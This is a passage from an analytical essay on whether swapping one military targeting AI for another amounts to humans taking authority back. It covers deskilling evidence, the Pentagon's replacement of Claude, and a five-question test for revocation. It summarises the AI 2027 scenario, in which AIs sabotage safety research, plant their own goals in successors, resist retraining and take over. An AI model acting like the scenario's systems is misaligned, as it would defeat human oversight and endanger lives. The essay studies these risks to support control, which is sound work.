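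A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors did better with the tool, and after losing it they did no worse than at the start. Some of them performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

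Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Skill may dip while people alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once they stop using it. If targeting is similar, officers who use a model on some shifts might do worse on their unaided shifts than officers who have stopped using it. This is only a plausible guess, because the two studies were small and measured different things. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence on lasting skill in only one study, the Polish one.

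Neither study covers the coalition's situation, because all the doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. Officers who handed their rulings to Model A stopped practising, and those who joined the post later have never practised. Hawley warns that operators who no longer control a system directly can lose basic proficiency. He recommends hands-on training with hard cases, and criticises the Army for drilling its Patriot crews in routines that left them unprepared for anything unusual.

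A military can preserve the skill while a model holds the role by having officers decide some of the cases. If officers had ruled on a random 5% of the coalition's targets, with their rulings taking effect, they would have handled 30 a day. This would have taken a combined five hours a day, or about two rulings for each of 13 officers, and produced 21,900 rulings over two years. The coalition would also have had human rulings to compare with Model A's, and might have noticed the low estimates much sooner.

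### The case that humans decide worse

Some people who have used these systems would rather trust the machine than a person. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes one of Abraham's sources, an officer who had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. The officer said that everyone there had lost somebody on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly". Anger, exhaustion and fear affect people's decisions in war, and a model does not get tired.

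People also make terrible mistakes without automation. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). All six crew members survived. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report, which it could not confirm, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. If so, one pilot shot down more friendly aircraft that morning than Patriot did during the whole invasion of Iraq.

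The objection is strong against returning every decision to people on principle. It is weaker against this coalition, which has to compare its officers with a model it has reason to distrust. All of Model A's 60 daily errors are wrongful approvals. If the officers were wrong on 15% of the 600 targets, they would make 90 errors. But if 60 of those were refusals of targets they should have approved, they would wrongly approve 30 strikes, half of Model A's number. A wrongful refusal can also lead to deaths, for example when it spares a rocket launcher, so the coalition would have to weigh the harm from each kind of error rather than just count errors.

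Human errors may also be easier to find and limit. An officer who is too angry to judge fairly affects only the targets assigned to that officer, and a colleague may notice, whereas a fault in Model A affects every file. This advantage shrinks if all the officers learned from the same log or work under the same commander, since they could then share a bias as thoroughly as copies of a model do.

The coalition can measure part of this before it commits. It could give officers and Model A the same files from past strikes with known death tolls, then compare their errors. The officers should work at the pace and in the conditions of the post, because the results of a rested officer with an hour to spare would reveal little about how an officer performs with 10 minutes at four in the morning. If the officers do worse even on civilian harm, the coalition would have good reason to look for another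 model or to give the officers more time.

Some decisions are too fast for even skilled people. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a mass ballistic missile attack calls for a high degree of automation, because operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. The coalition could leave its missile defences on automatic during such an attack and still return the targeting post to officers, because few of the 600 targets are threats that would hit within a minute.

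## When replacing the model counts as revocation

If the coalition cannot find enough officers for the targeting post, it may install Model B and announce that it has taken back the authority it gave to Model A. One could accept that claim, reject it, or say its truth depends on how the coalition made the change. Hardly anyone has argued these positions about a model in command, so the arguments below are partly reconstructed, with real people named where they have argued something close.

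### The case that replacement is revocation

After the change, Model A no longer has the authority the coalition gave it and cannot approve another strike. The coalition has also shown that people can dismiss a model that holds great power, which is much of what people mean by keeping AI under control. Meanwhile, the post keeps working, so a shortage of officers at a headquarters does not let a rocket launcher that appears that afternoon escape.

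Armies do something similar when they relieve an officer. In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly opposed his policy in the Korean War, and gave MacArthur's commands to Matthew Ridgway. Ridgway had the same powers over the same forces, but Truman had still revoked MacArthur's authority and shown that the president was in charge.

Among real officials, Emil Michael comes closest to this position, though he was talking about dependence on suppliers, not revoking an AI's authority. He told Vincent and other reporters that "the number one idea is to get multiple models". Applied to a command role, that policy would give people real power over each model, because if four models can do the job, commanders can remove any one of them and lose little.

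The comparison with an officer fails if the coalition's doubts extend beyond one model. Truman distrusted MacArthur but did not distrust generals as a group. MacArthur also had not built his replacement, Ridgway, whereas one model can help build the next. If Truman's government had doubted whether any general should command in Korea, appointing another would have solved nothing. Similarly, switching to Model B is a good response to distrust of Model A, but it doesn't settle whether an AI should approve strikes.

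### The case that it is not

The morning after Model B replaces Model A, the strike units still carry out an AI's rulings, and no person has decided on any of the targets. Model B can approve 600 strikes a day, as Model A could. The coalition has shown that it can choose between AIs, but it may still be unable to do without one. If governments can call this revocation, they can repeatedly claim to have regained control without returning any decisions to humans.

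*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of such an outcome. In this scenario, the AI systems of a fictional company called OpenBrain escape human control. In one of its two endings, the United States and China replace their most powerful AIs but gain nothing, because the old AIs designed the new one. The scenario concerns a whole society's dependence on AI and contains no general argument about revocation. But Lifland has described the gap between formal and real power that this position relies on. In episode 50 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026), he said that humans in that ending might technically have to approve things but would have little power, because the AIs were so capable.

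This position wrongly treats every AI in the post as the same holder. Suppose the general cancels the delegation order, officers run the post for two months, and the general then signs a new order for Model B. An AI is deciding again, but only because people who had a working alternative chose it, so it would be odd to say that nobody had revoked the first delegation.

### Five questions

Removing an AI system's authority is a *meaningful revocation* if the system no longer shapes the decisions and humans can choose not to give its role to any AI. Replacing the model may or may not meet this definition, and nobody has published a test for telling whether it does. The five questions below are a reconstruction from the evidence on delegation, training, testing and staffing.

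| Question | What a "no" leaves in place |
|---|---|
| Did the old authority lapse, so that the successor needed a fresh grant? | A delegation that nobody has decided to continue |
| Could humans have left the post without an AI? | Dependence on having some AI in the post |
| Is the successor's lineage independent of the incumbent? | The incumbent's influence on the rulings |
| Did people or systems independent of the incumbent test the successor? | Faults that the incumbent missed or concealed |
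| Can humans repeat the removal? | A successor that humans may be unable to dismiss |

A delegation order for "the approved system" requires no fresh grant of authority when the model is replaced, since the power passes to Model B as soon as the technical office lists it. An order that names Model A does require a new grant, but the general's signature on it is weak evidence that anybody reconsidered the delegation. Better evidence would be a written reason for giving the post to an AI at all, or new terms, such as a lower limit on civilian deaths.

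Whether humans could have left the post without an AI is the hardest thing to establish, because that did not happen. The coalition can find out only by trying. It could have officers hold the post for one unannounced day each month, which would take 13 officers if each target took 10 minutes. The answer also affects how much the new grant of authority means, because a general who has nobody else to give the post to will sign the new order whatever it contains.

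Replacing Model A with a Model B from an independent lineage ends Model A's influence but does not necessarily eliminate the fault, since a shared cause could produce the same fault in Model B. A coalition can therefore carry out a meaningful revocation and still install a bad model.

If only Model A tested Model B, Model B may be sound, but the coalition has no good reason to believe so. Unlike the other failures, this one can be fixed afterwards with new tests, provided the coalition can still act on the results.

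Replacing the model counts as revocation only if humans can remove the new model too. They need the legal right to do so, another holder ready to take over the command role, and a way to switch the model off that the model does not control. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff begin to suspect their most advanced AI after they have put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. A coalition that let Model B guard the targeting post's network would be making the same mistake.

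A replacement that passes on all five is a meaningful revocation, even though an AI holds the post again. The definition requires that humans could have left the post without an AI this time and could do so next time. If either condition fails, the replacement is not a meaningful revocation, however well it does otherwise.

### The Pentagon's change of models

Claude had no command role for the Pentagon to revoke when it removed the model. Officials argued about which company's models should take over Claude's work, and there is no public sign that they considered doing that work without a model.

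Staff probably could not have gone back to working entirely without AI, although some did return to searching data by hand. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of BBC reporting, attributes the late removal to the number of systems that Claude was built into. Office habits are also shifting towards dependence on AI. One official who uses GenAI.mil, the platform for everyday work, told Vincent about an "edict" to the official's team that all work must be run through AI at least once before anyone brings it in. The official wanted to make people learn a new skill, which is sensible, but an office run this way will get little practice at working without AI.

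The Pentagon did better on lineage and testing. The new models came from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they probably inherited little from Claude, although some workflows that staff built with Claude may survive. There is no public evidence that Claude helped test the new models.

The department can also dismiss the next model, at least if it has a replacement. With several suppliers under contract, it could probably make the next change faster than this one. But the only change it has practised is exchanging one model for others. 정 reports that the military's use of OpenAI's tools has grown, so the department could also come to rely heavily on one supplier again.

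### Three ways to replace Model A

The coalition could install a newer version from Model A's developer, buy a rival developer's model, or return the command role to officers for 60 days and then give it to the rival's model. The table is based on the assumptions that the current order names "the approved system", that Model A's developer uses Model A to test the new version, and that outsiders test the rival's model.

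| | Newer version of Model A | Rival's model | Officers for 60 days, then rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh grant? | No | No | Yes |
| Could humans have left the post without an AI? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, at the pace of a ceasefire |
| Independent lineage? | No | Yes, if its developer avoided Model A's output and log | Yes, on the same condition |
| Independent tests? | No | Yes | Yes, and against officers' rulings |
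| Can humans repeat the removal? | Unknown | Yes, if another model is ready | Yes, while officers stay in practice |

The newer version is an upgrade of Model A, even if the coalition calls it something else. It may well be better, because the developer may have found and fixed the fault. But Model A helped to make the newer version and evaluated the result, so the coalition has little evidence that the fault is fixed beyond the developer's assurance.

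Buying the rival's model ends Model A's influence if the new developer did not use the log. To that extent, replacement counts as revocation, and it could save many lives. But the command role passes to the rival's model without anyone deciding that it should, and nobody has learned whether officers could do the job.

Sixty days of human command would provide some of that knowledge. At the ceasefire rate of 60 proposals a day, nine people could check every target in full and make 3,600 rulings in that time. If one target in ten is again one that the order requires the holder to refuse, about 360 of the rulings would concern the kind of target on which Model A failed. The coalition could then test Model B against rulings made independently of Model A.

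However, nine people who can handle 60 targets a day have not shown that they could handle 600. The coalition would need 88 people to do the same checks at that rate. If the war resumed on the fifty-ninth day, the general would be under great pressure to sign the new order. This suggests that humans can leave the post without an AI in peacetime, but perhaps not in war.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

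The scenario is a harder test of the same questions because its AIs are far more capable than Model A and some of them scheme. It shows how a replacement could look convincing and achieve nothing, but because it is a forecast written as a story, it cannot show how likely its events are.

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research. Its job includes designing its successor, Agent-5. Staff notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as though it had been sabotaging that work. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials must vote on whether to keep using Agent-4,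 and the two endings follow from that vote.

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain then deploys Agent-5 under the supervision of three older models, two of them obsolete and the third Agent-4 itself. So the first replacement in this ending fails on both lineage and testing.

An AI may not be able to pass on its aims so reliably. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised the objection with Lifland that if people find it hard to give an AI the aims they want, an AI should find it hard too. Lifland agreed that the two problems are probably related, but he thought Agent-4 would put in perhaps a thousand times more effort than human researchers could, allowing for the quality of the work. Its task might also be easier, since it would only need to reproduce aims that an AI already has. *AI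 2027* adds that Agent-4 could try designs with copies of itself embedded in them.

Agent-5 later persuades American generals to overcome their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. In 2029 the United States and China, both heavily armed, agree to replace their AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries. America "ceremoniously" installs it on all its chips while international monitors watch. The old AIs, both misaligned, proposed the deal and designed the successor, and the monitors can check that the chips have changed but not what goals Consensus-1 has. A test that required only a fresh grant of authority might still be satisfied, because two governments negotiated and signed the change. By then no country can manage without an AI, and there is no rival to replace Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

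In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies' answers contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It restarts older models and trains a new one, Safer-1, that has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the company gives up a good deal of capability in order to read its AI's reasoning.

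This is the closest either ending comes to a meaningful revocation, but it is still incomplete. According to a footnote, OpenBrain used Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because people working alone could no longer keep up. Safer-1 is therefore only partly independent of Agent-4, and leaving the research to humans was apparently not an option. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but the researchers can see how by reading its reasoning, and they use what they learn to build Safer-2, which is aligned.

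The safeguards then weaken as the models improve. Safer-3 is harder to interpret than Safer-2, and it designs Safer-4, which is much more intelligent than any human. AIs write most of the tests that Safer-4 has to pass. Safer-4 and a misaligned Chinese AI then design their own version of Consensus-1, whose duty to enforce their treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. Neither country could rely on the treaty if the other could reprogram the enforcer. As a result, humans cannot repeat the removal. Most people in this ending live well, but only because Safer-4 has good aims, and they could do little if it didn't.

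### What the scenario's authors have revised

An appendix to *AI 2027* describes the slowdown ending as the course its writers thought most likely to leave humans in control from that starting point, but warns that it is not a recommendation. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem within two or three months, but could not make one seem realistic. He agreed with Filan that humanity is luckier in the published version than it should expect to be. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published an actual proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

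The AI 2027 forecasters have changed their dates more than once. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI of this kind, while their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. They relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect that a company will be able to do without its human researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they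 want the whole industry to pause or slow its work.

The scenario has one company well ahead of its competitors, because OpenAI seemed to be in that position when the authors began writing in early 2024. Lifland also now thinks a close race among several companies is more likely. That would give a military that wanted a successor from an independent lineage several good models to choose from. But Lifland is very unsure how strongly success or failure at alignment would be correlated between companies. If the correlation is strong, having more models to choose from would help less.

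### Harmless upgrades

A critic could object that even a bug fix would fail this test. Version 4.2 of Model A descends from version 4.1, comes from the same developer and takes over without a new decision. If the coalition had to bring in officers for 60 days before every small correction, it would stop either correcting its models or using the test.

The objection misunderstands the purpose of the questions, which is to help decide whether a change takes authority back from an AI. A bug fix doesn't take authority back, but normally nobody claims that it does. The coalition is therefore justified in installing version 4.2. It would have a problem if it had distrusted version 4.1 or told its parliament that the new version had put humans back in control.

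Still, the critic is right that the line between an upgrade and a replacement is blurred. After eight quarterly upgrades, the model in the post could be very different from the one the general approved, even though no single upgrade was large enough to raise the question of replacement. Reviewing every upgrade would be tedious, and people would soon stop reading the reviews. A 90-day limit on the delegation order would work better.

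### When the human return is a formality

The other objection is that officers could hold the post for 60 days and change nothing. Suppose they approve Model A's list at 20 seconds a target. The old order has lapsed, humans have held the post, and the general has signed a new grant. The coalition has formally met every requirement, but Model A has in effect been deciding on targets throughout. *AI 2027* describes an extreme version, in which Agent-5 still needs permission for its most important decisions and the authorities almost always give it.

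This objection is correct, but it is an equal problem for the view that only a return to humans counts as revocation, because a return needs the same scrutiny as a replacement. The coalition has to know whether the officers could have ruled without the model and whether their evidence came from a source other than the model.

The coalition could plant old files in the queue to check whether the officers were catching Model A's errors. It could also switch Model A off for the last two weeks. If the officers' work continued much as before, humans could leave the post without an AI. If the rulings stopped or turned into guesswork, the officers had been depending on the model, and the general would have no working alternative to weigh against Model B.
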